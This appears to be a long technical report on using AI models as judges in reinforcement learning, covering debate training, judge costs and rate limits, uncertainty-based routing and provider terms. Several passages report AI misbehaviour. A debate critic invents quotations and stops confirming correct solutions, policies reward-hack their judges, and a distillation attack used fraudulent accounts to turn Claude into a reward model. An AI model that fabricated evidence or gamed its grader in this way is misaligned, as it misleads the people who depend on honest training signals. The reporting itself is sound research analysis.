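Debate closed about 45% of the gap between plain AI feedback and the true answers. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the peak, when the policy trained with debate kept its accuracy and the judge remained reliable for much longer. This helps on tasks without an answer key, where developers can't tell when to stop training.

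The comparison is not entirely even, because the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and trained the solver on only about half of each batch. Both differences slow the policy's learning, so they probably explain part of the delay in reward hacking. They don't obviously explain the higher peak, though it is higher by only two percentage points.

The debate also needed a word limit on critiques. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. The solver learns nothing from a critic that always wins. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, and all three kept the game balanced. But a critic may not be able to explain a subtle error in so few words.

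Even with the limit, the critic was not honest. Its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely did and instead looked for ambiguities in the problem's wording. When the researchers weakened the judge further, by removing its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic started inventing quotations from the solution. Policies also fooled this weaker judge sooner. Letting the solver answer the critique brought the policy's accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge and a single critique.

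A weaker judge can train a stronger policy if the policy's own ability helps with the judging, but the training must be set up carefully. A fixed critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than plain AI feedback. Kenton and colleagues cite a similar experiment in which debate raised accuracy but worsened exploitation of the judge. All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a critic can point to a definite error. On questions of taste or values, a persuasive critic may be harder to tell from a correct one.

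### Who has a stronger teacher

Developers behind the frontier can use a rival's model as a stronger judge. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic said that DeepSeek's prompts included grading tasks designed to make Claude act as a reward model for reinforcement learning.

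Leading developers have stronger models to teach their smaller ones. Anthropic notes that these developers routinely distil their large models into cheaper versions, and the large models can also act as judges. But for its most capable model, a leading developer has to use a judge that is at best about as strong as the model itself. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next. Such a judge may match the policy at the start of training and be weaker for most of the run, as in their experiment.

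A judge from the same company may also share the policy's mistakes. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as solvers and judges on nine sets of problems. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Judges helped most with answers from other families and least with their own answers, measured by how much more accurate the accepted answers were than all the solver's answers.

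Part of the reason may be that newer models already check their work while solving, so a second check by the same model adds little. Lu and colleagues found signs of such checking in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of those from the DeepSeek family, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. These results suggest that a leading developer might do better with a rival's model of similar strength as the judge than with its own previous model, if the rival allows it.

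Another option is to have the weaker model write critiques instead of verdicts, as in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026). A frozen copy of the strong policy reads the weak model's critique of each of the policy's answers. The policy learns to reproduce what that copy would write, so it doesn't need critiques after training. The weak model doesn't have to know the correct answer or decide whether the policy's answer is right, and there is no score for the policy to exploit. The method still depends on the strong model making good use of the critique, because a misleading one could teach it a new mistake.

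## What the judge costs, and designs that call it less often

Direct AI feedback needs a verdict on every answer the policy writes during training. Part of premise 5 is that developers can afford that many verdicts. At current list prices they can for most research-sized runs, but the cost depends heavily on the length of the run, how the judge compares answers, and most of all the choice of model.

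### Counting the calls

With pointwise judging, the number of calls is

steps × prompts per step × answers per prompt.

A training run of 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, needs 76,800 judge calls, one per answer. A run like Lee and colleagues' summarisation experiment needs over 900,000. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps with eight answers per prompt. If their batch size of 1,024 counts prompts, the judge scored about 9.8 million answers in the longest runs. Their reasoning judges used as many GPUs as the policy's training did.

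Pairwise judging needs more calls. Comparing every pair among n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 calls per prompt, and twice as many if the judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel its position bias.

| Answers per prompt | One score each | Every pair once | Every pair in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |

With eight answers per prompt, the 300-step run would need 268,800 calls to compare each pair once, or 537,600 to compare each pair in both orders. That is 3.5 or 7 times as many calls as a pointwise judge would need. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise one on the same hardware, so they kept their pairwise experiment small.

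The number of calls doesn't have to grow quadratically. Comparing each answer with one fixed reference answer takes n calls, and a knockout tournament takes n − 1. A knockout finds a strong answer but gives little information about how the others rank, whereas GRPO needs a score for every answer in the group.

Repeated votes also add up. Kenton and colleagues' judge voted eight times on each debated answer, which multiplies the number of verdicts by eight.

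### From calls to hours

Two things determine how long the policy has to wait for its scores. One is latency, the time the judge takes to reply to a single request. The other is the rate limit, a provider's cap on the requests or tokens that a customer may use per minute. In ordinary training the policy cannot update until the last verdict of the step has arrived, so each step waits for roughly the longer of

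- the latency of the slowest call, and
- the number of calls divided by the number allowed per minute.

Xu and colleagues were limited to 200 requests a minute. At that rate, the 256 calls in each step take 77 seconds, and the 300-step run spends 6.4 hours waiting. At 4,000 requests a minute, the calls go out within four seconds, and the wait depends on the slowest reply. If the slowest reply took 30 seconds at every step, the run would wait 2.5 hours. Training code can shorten the wait by sending each answer to the judge as soon as the policy finishes it, while the policy is still writing the others.

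Current limits are much higher than 200 requests a minute. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists at least 4,000 for each of the company's newest models, even on the lowest of three standard tiers. But a judge that writes out its reasoning reaches the limit on output tokens first. The table assumes 1,000 output tokens per verdict, close to the 982 that Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge wrote on average at its highest reasoning setting.

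| Judge | | Lowest tier | Middle tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Verdicts per minute | 100 | 300 | 800 |
| | Time for 76,800 | 12.8 hours | 4.3 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5 | Verdicts per minute | 400 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| | Time for 76,800 | 3.2 hours | 1.3 hours | 38 minutes |

OpenAI's *Compare models* lists limits of 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute, depending on the customer's tier. If input and output both count towards the limit and each call uses 2,000 tokens in total, the highest limit allows 20,000 calls a minute. At that rate, the judge could give all the verdicts for a run the size of Lee and colleagues' in about 45 minutes, not counting latency.

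Reinforcement learning fits these allowances poorly, because it sends hundreds of requests at once and then none while the policy updates. Anthropic also limits how fast a customer's usage may grow, and a burst within a few seconds can trigger an error even when the customer is below the per-minute limit. The company advises spreading requests evenly, which is easier if the training code sends each answer to the judge as soon as it is generated.

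If the judge is too slow, developers can pay more for faster output. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a fast mode that produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second for double the price.

### From calls to dollars

Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. A judge's input is its instructions, the prompt and the answer, and its output is its reasoning and score. The next table uses list prices from autumn 2026 and assumes 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per call.

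| Judge | Price per million tokens, input / output | One call | 76,800 calls | 900,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, or OpenAI's most capable model | $8 / $40 | 4.8 cents | $3,686 | $43,200 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 2.4 cents | $1,843 | $21,600 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, or OpenAI's model for everyday work | $2 / $10 | 1.2 cents | $922 | $10,800 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.06 cents | $46 | $540 |

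For 9.8 million verdicts, the cheapest judge costs about $5,900 and the most expensive about $472,000, which is 80 times as much. Only the length of the run affects the bill more than the choice of model.

A small customer may also hit a spending cap. Anthropic stops access for the rest of the month once the customer's monthly bill reaches $500 on the lowest tier, $1,000 on the middle one or $200,000 on the highest. A 76,800-call run with Claude Fable 5.2 would stop partway on the two lower tiers unless the developers got a higher limit.

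Human labels cost far more per verdict than AI judgments. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, which is at least 20 times the price of a call to the most expensive judge in the table and over 1,600 times the price of a call to the cheapest. But developers using RLHF pay for a dataset once and can then score any number of answers with the reward model. At a dollar each, 33,000 human comparisons cost $33,000, less than 900,000 verdicts from the most expensive judge. With direct AI feedback, developers also pay for verdicts again in every run, so ten trial runs to find good settings cost ten times as much as one.

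Output accounts for at least four-fifths of the price of each call in the table, so the obvious way to save money is to have the judge write less. Liu and colleagues tried this by training three versions of their 8-billion-parameter judge on reasoning of different lengths.

| Average reasoning per verdict | Agreement with the gold standard (α) |
|---|---|
| 43 tokens | 0.80 |
| 200 tokens | 0.86 |
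| 982 tokens | 0.89 |

The 43-token judge led to more severe reward hacking than the 200-token judge, and both produced policies with lower gold scores on average than the 982-token judge did. Those scores may exaggerate the benefit of long reasoning, because the invented rules also fooled the gold standard. Still, hacking was worse with very short reasoning, so shortening the judge's reasoning to save money is risky without testing the resulting policy.

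Caching the judge's instructions, which every call repeats, saves little on a short call. Anthropic charges 2.5% of the usual input price for text that Claude Fable 5.2 reads from its cache. If 600 of the 1,000 input tokens were repeats, caching would save just under half a cent on a 4.8-cent call, ignoring the small charge for storing the text. Caching saves a larger share of the cost when the judge has a long rubric and gives a short verdict. Long answers also cost more to judge. Reading a 20,000-token record of a software agent's work would cost 16 cents at the top price.

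Providers give their largest discounts for work that can wait. Anthropic and OpenAI both halve their prices for batch jobs, which they process when capacity allows. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview* lists the same discount for jobs that can take up to 24 hours. For some models, OpenAI's *Flagship models* also lists 30% off for a two-hour window and 40% off for an eight-hour one.

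These discounts suit a developer labelling a fixed dataset, but not one training a policy that needs the judge's scores before each update. If each of 300 steps involved the full two-hour wait, the run would take 25 days. With a 24-hour wait, it would take 300 days. In practice, batch pricing makes distilled AI feedback cheaper but doesn't change the price of direct feedback.

List prices have been falling as models improve. Anthropic still offers the older Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 and $75 per million tokens, nearly four times the price of Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI charged $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by early December its most capable model cost $8 and $40. A direct-feedback run that is hard to afford now may be easy to afford within a year or two, though developers may prefer to spend the savings on a stronger judge or a longer run.

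### A project that could not afford direct judging

Even cheap calls add up when training needs a very large number of them. Whittingham's *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback on Alignment with Human Values* describes a project with a budget of about $100 and four working weeks. The project aimed to train an agent to respect human values without telling the agent or the judge which values were at stake.

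The agent was a robot that had to reach a piece of fruit in a simulated home, a grid of 14 by 12 tiles. Whittingham placed a cat roughly between the robot and the fruit, and the robot killed the cat if it moved onto the cat's tile.

The first reward depended only on finding the fruit quickly. After about a million episodes, the robot found the fruit 99.0% of the time, but the cat survived in only 37.6% of episodes.

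Whittingham then sent the images from 10,000 of this robot's episodes to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model had to describe what had happened, assess whether the robot's actions aligned with human values, and end with a yes or no. The prompt did not mention the cat. Judging all 10,000 episodes in batch mode cost $20.

| | Judge approved | Judge disapproved |
|---|---|---|
| Cat survived | 3,748 | 12 |
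| Cat died | 188 | 6,052 |

The judge missed 3.0% of the deaths, often because it mistook the bloodstain for a spill the robot was trying to clean up. It disapproved of 0.3% of the harmless episodes, sometimes because of objects that were not in the images.

The simplest next step would have been for GPT-4o-mini to judge every episode during training. But training needed about a million episodes, and each request took three to six seconds. A million verdicts would have cost $2,000 at the batch price, or about $4,000 with live calls, which OpenAI's *Pricing* lists at twice the batch rate for GPT-4o-mini.

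Cost was a harder obstacle to remove than time. Getting the verdicts one call at a time would have taken 35 to 69 days, but making a hundred calls in parallel would have cut that to between 8 and 17 hours, comparable to the 10 hours it took to train the first robot on a laptop.

Whittingham fitted a reward model to the judge's 10,000 verdicts. It correctly predicted the verdict on 97.6% of 2,000 held-out episodes. In the new training runs, the robot earned nothing if the reward model predicted disapproval. Otherwise, it earned a reward for finding the fruit quickly, or a small reward if time ran out without harm.

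Training started from the fruit-seeking robot and ran for two rounds, with the second continuing from the result of the first. Between rounds, Whittingham raised the reward for running out of time harmlessly and reduced the penalty for slowness, but collected no new verdicts.

| | Fruit-seeking robot | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat survived | 37.6% | 93.6% | 96.9% |
| Fruit found | 99.0% | 89.9% | 94.1% |
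| Average steps per episode | 11.5 | 20.7 | 17.2 |

The reward model may have corrected some of the judge's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini's verdict matched the cat's fate in 98.0% of the 10,000 episodes, so a network that had learned only to detect the cat's death would match the verdict about 98% of the time. The reward model matched the verdict 97.6% of the time, so many of its apparent errors may be cases where the judge was wrong about the cat and the network was right. This can happen when a judge's errors are scattered.

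The wording of the question mattered much more than these errors. In one version of the prompt, Whittingham asked whether the robot's actions "violate human values" instead of whether they "align with" them. The judge disapproved of almost every episode, which made the verdicts useless for training. Testing each candidate prompt on 100 episodes before buying the full set of labels would have cost about 20 cents at the batch price.

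### Drift comes back with the fitted network

Fitting a reward model made the project affordable, but it also brought back the problem that direct judging was supposed to avoid, because the reward model had to score behaviour unlike its training data. All 10,000 labelled episodes came from the fruit-seeking robot, which moved quickly and usually killed the cat. The trained robots took longer routes and sometimes hesitated near the cat. GPT-4o-mini never labelled those new episodes, so its ability to judge them did not affect training.

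In this case the drift did little visible harm. A single event decided nearly every verdict, and the network could probably recognise it on any route. Unlike most language tasks, the game also recorded the actual outcome, so Whittingham could see that the cat really survived more often, not just that the reward model predicted it would.

Whittingham notes, for example, that a robot that had learned only to spare cats might run over a dog if the home also contained one. The fitted reward model would not catch this either, because its input was a simplified grid with separate layers for the robot, the fruit, the cat and the accessible tiles, but none for a dog. GPT-4o-mini, which was given images, could probably have recognised the dog with the same prompt. The distilled model reproduced the judge's assessments of the old episodes without retaining its ability to assess new ones.

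The same thing can happen with language. Liu and colleagues fitted non-reasoning judges to gpt-oss-120b's scores, and every policy eventually exploited them. These judges had learned from only about a sixtieth of the number of answers that a 9.8-million-answer run produces, and the researchers had deliberately taken all the judges' training answers from models other than the ones they later trained. Fitting a network to a strong judge's scores therefore does not make it as robust as the judge.

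Collecting fresh verdicts reduces this problem at modest cost. For a run the size of Lee and colleagues', three rounds of relabelling take 90,000 calls instead of 900,000. Because those labels can wait for a batch job, they cost about a twentieth as much if each call uses the same number of tokens. The top judge in the price table would cost $2,160 instead of $43,200. Pairs use more tokens than single answers, so the actual saving is slightly smaller.

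This trade-off is worthwhile if the reward model stays accurate between refits. But if the policy finds an error soon after one refit, it can exploit that error until the next refit.

### Asking only about unfamiliar comparisons

Xu and colleagues tried to combine a reward model's speed with a strong judge's accuracy in a single training run. The reward model compares every pair of answers and measures how unfamiliar the pair is. The training code sends only the unfamiliar pairs to DeepSeek-R1, the judge that outperformed this reward model on their fixed tests.

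For a prompt x and answers y₁ and y₂, the reward model gives a score p, which is positive if it prefers y₁, and an uncertainty u. The developers choose a threshold ū. The training code then uses

- p(x, y₁, y₂) if u(x, y₁, y₂) ≤ ū
- J(x, y₁, y₂) if u(x, y₁, y₂) > ū

J is 2 if the judge prefers y₁, −2 if it prefers y₂ and 0 for a tie. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a score difference of 2 gives the higher-scoring response an 88% chance of winning.

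The uncertainty comes from a method known as a spectral-normalized Gaussian process. The network first condenses the prompt and the two answers into a list of numbers, and a fixed random transformation turns that list into a feature vector φ. The uncertainty is

u = √(1 + λ · φᵀSφ), where S⁻¹ = τI + Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ.

The sum runs over the training comparisons, where φᵢ is the feature vector of comparison i and qᵢ is the reward model's probability that the first answer wins. I is the identity matrix, and λ and τ are constants. Each training comparison lowers the uncertainty for inputs with similar features, so u is close to 1 in well-covered regions and grows with distance from the training data.

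Suppose a new pair has the same features as some of the training comparisons and nothing in common with the rest, and the reward model gave the two responses in each matching comparison an even chance of being preferred. With the constants used in the experiments (λ = 10 and τ = 0.001) and a feature vector of length 1, the uncertainty would be about 2.2 with 10 matching comparisons, 1.34 with 50 and 1.18 with 100. Xu and colleagues tried thresholds between 1.2 and 1.45, so a few dozen close matches would be enough for such a pair not to be sent to the judge.

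The uncertainty u measures a lack of training data, and a judge with broader knowledge is more likely to help when data is lacking. Sending the judge every pair of answers with nearly equal reward scores could also include pairs that score closely because people are divided about them, where a second opinion adds little.

Pairwise scores suit this purpose better than pointwise ones. Preference data determine only the differences between scores, so uncertainty about a single answer's score has no clear meaning.

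Xu and colleagues trained the policy with an algorithm called RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. An answer's advantage is the average of its pairwise scores against the others. Suppose the reward model gives an answer 0.5 against one rival and −0.3 against another, and the judge prefers it to a third, which scores 2. Its advantage is then (0.5 − 0.3 + 2) / 3, or about 0.73, and most of that comes from the judge's verdict.

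On the fixed tests, choosing pairs by uncertainty worked better than choosing the same number at random. The next table shows the percentage of pairs that the combined system ranked correctly.

| Test | Share sent to the judge | Uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
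| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending pairs to the judge at random closed a share of the gap between reward model and judge roughly equal to the share of pairs sent, as expected. Sending the most uncertain pairs instead closed 86% of the gap on RewardBench with 42.5% of pairs sent, and 69% on the harder RM-Bench with 44.1% sent.

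The number of calls slightly understates how long uncertainty routing takes compared with random routing, because the judge takes longer on uncertain pairs. On RM-Bench, sending 44.1% of the pairs to the judge took 3,007 seconds with uncertainty routing and 2,615 with random routing. But uncertainty routing was still more accurate when the time was equal. On RewardBench, sending 719 uncertain pairs took about nine minutes, as did sending 1,270 random ones, and accuracy was 90.6% with the uncertain pairs and 89.1% with the random ones.

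### How much the trained policy gained

The training experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy and 19,456 prompts, with four answers to each. Four answers make six pairs, so the run contained 116,736 comparisons. Sending all of them to DeepSeek-R1 at 200 requests a minute would have taken 9.7 hours. The thresholds reduced this to between 38 and 107 minutes.

Xu and colleagues evaluated the policies on three benchmarks in which GPT-4-class models judge the answers. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 measure the share of comparisons a policy wins against an older version of GPT-4. The AlpacaEval results here are adjusted for answer length. MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10.

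| Source of the reward | Judge calls | Time at 200 a minute | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 24.5% | 22.31% | 7.47 |
| Reward model only | 0 | – | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| Judge for uncertain pairs | 7,668 | 38 min | 28.9% | 26.28% | 7.65 |
| | 10,522 | 53 min | 28.9% | 26.34% | 7.63 |
| | 21,363 | 107 min | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
| Judge for random pairs | 7,523 | 38 min | 26.5% | 25.70% | 7.71 |
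| | 10,854 | 54 min | 27.7% | 25.14% | 7.41 |
| | 20,474 | 102 min | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

The gains from the judge were small. On Arena-Hard, the reward model alone raised the win rate by 3.6 percentage points, and more than 21,000 judge calls added another 1.7. The confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so the judge's gain could be due to chance. Uncertainty routing beat random routing at every threshold on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, so it probably has some real advantage. But on MT-Bench, the policy with the fewest randomly routed calls tied for the best score.

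The method had little opportunity to help against policy drift in this experiment, because the whole run had only 76 updates of 256 prompts each. The policy's answers also appeared much closer to the reward model's training data than the test pairs did. A threshold of 1.30 sent more than 40% of the pairs in each fixed test to the judge, but only 9.0% of those in training. The tests contain many mathematics and coding problems, while the training prompts were more general instructions, like those in the reward model's data. Results on such tests may therefore exaggerate how often the judge is needed during ordinary chatbot training.

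Xu and colleagues did not train a policy with the judge deciding every pair, so we cannot tell whether routing kept most of the judge's benefit or whether this judge had little benefit on these prompts.

### Confident mistakes

Routing cannot correct the reward model's mistakes on pairs where its uncertainty, u, is low. The formula for u depends on where the training comparisons lie, not on whether their labels were right. If the labellers consistently preferred confident answers, the reward model has many examples of that preference, so u is low and the judge is never called on the pairs where the preference leads to a mistake.

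The fixed tests show how common such cases can be. On RM-Bench, the system sent 44.1% of the pairs to the judge and was still six percentage points less accurate than the judge alone. All of that difference came from pairs left to the reward model. On the hard pairs, the system was right 65.3% of the time, 14 points below the judge.

Training could make this worse. The judge corrects some of the reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers, so a policy gains most by exploiting the errors on familiar-looking ones. If the reward model overrates a confident tone throughout its training data, the policy can sound steadily more confident without ever crossing the threshold for calling the judge.

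Sending the judge a random sample of the comparisons left to the reward model would reveal many of these errors. With the lowest threshold, the reward model handled about 95,000 comparisons without the judge. Checking 2% of them would have taken some 1,900 extra calls, or less than 10 minutes at 200 a minute. If the judge disagreed with the reward model increasingly often as training went on, the developers would know that the policy was producing responses that the reward model misjudged but the uncertainty score did not flag. Xu and colleagues also suggest retraining the reward model on the judge's verdicts, or sending the most uncertain pairs to people.

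Lower prices have weakened the case for routing since the experiment. Xu and colleagues attribute their limit of 200 requests a minute to their budget and how early they did the work. At 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens per call, sending 7,668 comparisons to a judge at the highest price in the table costs $368, while sending all 116,736 to GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $70.

Whether that is the better choice depends on how accurate the cheap judge is. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, GPT-6 Luna ranked explanations almost perfectly once the question was well worded. But in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the policy learned to exploit its judge, the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini. Developers can compare a cheap judge with an expensive one on 1,000 of the policy's own answers for about $50, and repeat the comparison as the policy changes.

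## Depending on the company that runs the judge

Premise 5 also requires dependable terms. A developer that uses another company's judge depends on that company's release schedule, servers, content rules and contract. Developers can guard against most technical failures, but a contract that forbids the training is harder to get around.

### Retirement and silent replacement

Providers retire old models to free computing capacity for new ones. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice (*Model deprecations*). OpenAI promises six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. Google promises "advance notice" but sets no minimum (*Gemini deprecations*). The most recent Google case in the table appears in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's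 announcements.

| Provider | Minimum notice | Recent case | Requests after that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: notice on October 14, 2026, shutdown on January 14, 2027 | Fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on November 23, 2026, retirement on January 22, 2027 | Fail |
| Google, via Releasebot | None stated | Gemini 4 Argon: notice on December 1, 2026, replacement on December 15 | Go to Gemini 4 Carbon |

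OpenAI gave three months' notice of the shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half its stated minimum. A customer complained on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

Most of the training runs described so far would finish well within 60 days, so a retirement with that much notice seldom interrupts one. It mainly affects developers who want to repeat or extend a run later. Whittingham's robot and two of Mahmoud and colleagues' policies learned from GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI will also shut down on January 14. After that, nobody will be able to repeat those experiments through the standard service, although OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for retired models. Customers who fine-tuned a judge on OpenAI's platform lose access to it when its base model is shut down.

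Silent replacement is more dangerous than a shutdown, because training continues with a different judge. On October 8, 2026, Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, eight weeks after its general release, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Releasebot, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have also gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since December 1. Norman and colleagues found almost no position bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but developers can't assume the same of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

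On Google's cloud platform, by contrast, a request for a retired model typically returns an error, according to Google's *Model versions*. The error is better for a training run because it alerts the developers before a new judge has affected the policy.

Resellers can also switch models. In *Does Vercel actually have gemini-3-pro access, or is it counterfeit?*, James asked the hosting company Vercel whether it was providing Gemini 3 Pro, after benchmark results suggested it wasn't. Vercel replied that it had rerouted requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro to avoid downtime for customers.

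### How a version change becomes a reward

Suppose GRPO compares four equally good answers while the provider is switching versions. The old version gives two of them a 7, and the new version, which is slightly more generous, gives the other two an 8. The mean is 7.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. The policy learns to write more answers like the last two, although the only difference was which version scored them. A gap of a tenth of a point would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

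If each answer is scored by a version picked at random, these errors partly cancel over many groups and mostly slow training down. They do more harm if the version depends on the answer. For example, if the provider sends long requests to servers running a different version, training could make the policy's answers longer or shorter for no good reason.

A change of judge version between two training steps is less harmful, because every answer in a group then gets its score from the same version and a uniform rise of one point cancels out. But the new version may also prefer different answers, which changes what the policy is learning. The average reward may also jump, and developers could mistake the jump for progress.

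Developers can avoid planned changes to the judge by requesting one exact version, which is called pinning. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not update the weights or configuration behind a model ID, though some shorter names for older models point to the latest dated version. Anthropic can still change the systems around the model, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the code that selects each token, and it acknowledges that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

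The differences are not always minor. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025 without any change of model name. One bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, 0.8% of them at first and 16% in the worst hour. If Sonnet 4 had been judging answers in groups of eight during that hour, with one request per answer, and each request had an independent 16% chance of going to the wrong server, about 75% of the groups would have included verdicts from both kinds of server. At 0.8%, about 6% would have.

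Another bug could remove the most probable token from consideration, forcing a judge about to give a 7 to write something else. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem, and the company did not start investigating until late in the month.

Developers can check the judge themselves by having it rescore the same 200 stored answers at intervals during training. If the change in one answer's score between two scorings has a standard deviation of half a point, the average change over 200 answers has a standard error of about 0.035 points, so a real shift of a tenth of a point would be noticeable. But the check would probably miss a bug like the first one in its early weeks, because a fault in 0.8% of requests would affect only one or two of the 200 answers.

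Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, and developers used to set it to zero to make verdicts more repeatable. Anthropic removed the setting from the latest version of its interface in October 2026, and Google deprecated it in July. Averaging several verdicts on the same answer also reduces the variation, but each extra verdict requires another call.

### Failed calls

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's *Business Terms* both provide access "as is", without guaranteeing uninterrupted service. A call can also fail if the customer has reached a rate limit or the judge takes too long to reply.

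If a call to the judge fails and the training code waits and tries again, the run only loses time. Recording the failed call as a score of 0 does damage. Suppose three answers in a group each score 7 and the call for a fourth, equally good answer fails. With the 0 included, the mean is 5.25 and the standard deviation is about 3.03. The fourth answer gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58 each, so training pushes the policy away from a good answer.

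The penalty grows with group size. When one call fails among n equally good answers, the affected answer gets −√(n − 1), which is −2.65 in a group of eight. A 300-step run with 32 prompts per step has 9,600 groups of that size. If 1% of calls failed at random, about 740 of the groups would contain at least one false zero.

Failures may not be random, however. A long answer takes the judge longer to evaluate, so its evaluation is more likely to time out. If the code scores those failures as zero, the policy will learn to write shorter answers whether or not they are better.

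The training code should retry a failed call after increasingly long pauses. If the call still fails, the code can exclude the answer from the group's mean and standard deviation and set its advantage to zero. In the example, the three remaining scores are equal, so the group has no effect on the policy, which is the right result. During a long outage, developers can save the policy and pause the run. A backup judge is safe only if it rescores the whole group, because mixing two judges' scores creates the same problem as a version change.

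### Refusals and built-in rules

A judge may also refuse to score an answer because of its content. Anthropic's *Privacy and legal* help pages list an article about the error "Output blocked by content filtering policy". A developer training a model to be harmless needs verdicts on harmful answers, which are the ones a judge is most likely to refuse to score.

Leaving out missing scores is the right approach when the judge fails at random, but it works badly when the judge refuses to score harmful answers. Suppose four answers deserve scores of 7, 7, 4 and 1, and the judge refuses to score the last because it is the most harmful.

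| Deserved score | Advantage with all four scores | Advantage when the judge refuses the last |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 4 | −0.30 | −1.41 |
| 1 | −1.51 | 0 |

When the judge refuses to score the worst answer, that answer escapes any penalty and most of the penalty falls on a merely poor one. Giving every refused answer the lowest score would solve the problem in this run, but in a run meant to produce a good medical or security assistant, it would train the policy to avoid legitimate but sensitive questions. Developers therefore have to record refusals separately from technical failures and send at least a sample of the refused answers to another judge or to people.

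Even when the judge does give a score, its maker's rules affect that score. The developers may ask it to reward frank, detailed answers about drug doses, but it may have been trained to prefer cautious ones. Bai and colleagues used their own company's model to apply their constitution, so the same company chose both the principles and the judge's training. A developer using an outside judge writes only the rubric. Comparing the judge's scores with those of human experts on a few hundred sensitive answers would show whether it marks frank answers down. The comparison needs to be repeated, because Anthropic can change its safety classifiers without changing the model ID.

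Sensitive training data can also put the customer's account at risk. Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend access if it reasonably believes a customer is violating its usage policy. It promises reasonable efforts to give notice but accepts no liability for the customer's losses.

### What the contracts allow

Under the same terms, customers may not use the service "to train competing AI models" without Anthropic's express approval. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* permits training classifiers, summarisation tools and other specialised models that don't compete with its own. It prohibits training general-purpose chatbots and other models for open-ended text, as well as "using Outputs as training targets".

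Neither document mentions grading. In distilled AI feedback, the judge's labels are the reward model's training targets. In direct AI feedback, the policy learns from its own answers and the judge's verdicts only determine how strongly it learns from each one, so a developer could argue that the verdicts are not targets. That argument probably doesn't help a developer of a rival chatbot, because the ban in the commercial terms depends on why the customer uses the service, not on the kind of output.

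OpenAI's Services Agreement prohibits customers from using output to develop competing models, "except for a Permitted Exception". Its *Business Terms* contain the same ban with two exceptions. Customers may fine-tune OpenAI's own models, and they may develop models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they don't distribute or sell those models. A reward model that never leaves the company might count as a classifier, but a chatbot trained on the reward model's scores would not, and OpenAI could argue that output from its models had helped to develop the chatbot. The clause does not mention grading either.

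Google's Gemini terms also restrict developing competing models, yet Google sells judging as a service. According to Releasebot, Google released Gemini Decision 1 in November 2026 for fast yes-or-no, categorical and rubric-based decisions.

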